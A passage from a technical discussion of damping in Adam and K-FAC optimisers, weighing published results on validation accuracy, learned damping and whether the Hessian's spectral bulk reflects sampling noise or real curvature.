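| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 75.7% | 74.0% | 76.6% |

The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over five runs and the ImageNet figures are averages over three, except for the ImageNet result with small damping, which comes from a single run. K-FAC showed the same tendency. At a learning rate of 0.0001, reducing its damping from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered validation accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.2% to 56.0%.

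These results make a good case for tuning the damping, but they have a simpler explanation. Adam with large damping is almost the same as SGD. At a learning rate of 0.001 and δ = 0.005, a weight with small gradients moves by 0.2 times its average gradient. After adjusting for the different momentum conventions, this corresponds to SGD with a rate of 0.02, close to the SGD baseline's 0.01, so the similar accuracy of the two on CIFAR-100 is not surprising. Damped Adam did better than SGD on ImageNet, so some adaptation was useful there, but this does not show whether damping helped by suppressing noise.

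Granziol and Baskerville also updated the damping during training, by estimating the variance of the Hessian every 100 steps. With K-FAC at a learning rate of 0.0001, training diverged under low fixed damping but converged quickly under learned damping from three starting values. At a rate of 0.001, the best run with learned damping beat SGD in a third as many epochs, although each epoch took twice as long as with fixed damping. With Adam, learned damping gave only small gains until they also raised the learning rate fivefold early in training.

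However, the published algorithm does not isolate the noise. To remove the average Hessian H̄ from its estimate, it should subtract |H̄v|² for a random unit vector v, but it subtracts (vᵀH̄v)², which is usually far smaller. The result is close to the mean squared eigenvalue of the whole batch Hessian, including outliers and any real bulk. Damping learned this way increases whenever curvature increases, whether or not noise is the cause, and that alone could prevent divergence.

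### Damping when the bulk is partly real

The case for some damping holds even if the bulk is not pure noise, because cs²/D is positive whenever there is sampling error, and true curvature in the bulk only changes D. But the claim that bulk directions carry no information about the true loss is wrong if the true curvatures in those directions differ by more than the noise.

Meterez and colleagues found evidence of real curvature in the tail of their transformer's spectrum. The spectrum of the rescaled Gauss-Newton matrix was largely the same on 100 million tokens as on ten million, even deep in the tail, whereas pure sampling noise would have shrunk by a factor of 3.2. But if tokens were independent, the mean square of the noise would be about 150 times as large on a single batch of 64 sequences as on ten million tokens. An optimiser that estimated curvature from one such batch could still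 need substantial damping.

Too much damping slows training if the bulk is real. On a quadratic loss with accurate curvature, each step with learning rate η and damping δ removes a fraction ηλ/(λ + δ) of the remaining distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature λ. Where λ is a hundredth of δ, progress is about 100 times slower than without damping. The transformer's removable loss appeared to be spread widely over the tail, so its best damping could be well below the value implied by a pure-noise bulk.

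Damping also does little to correct errors in the sharp directions, which the argument treats as reliable. Tatzel and colleagues found a roughly tenfold overestimate in those directions, and adding a constant much smaller than the top eigenvalues would hardly change it.
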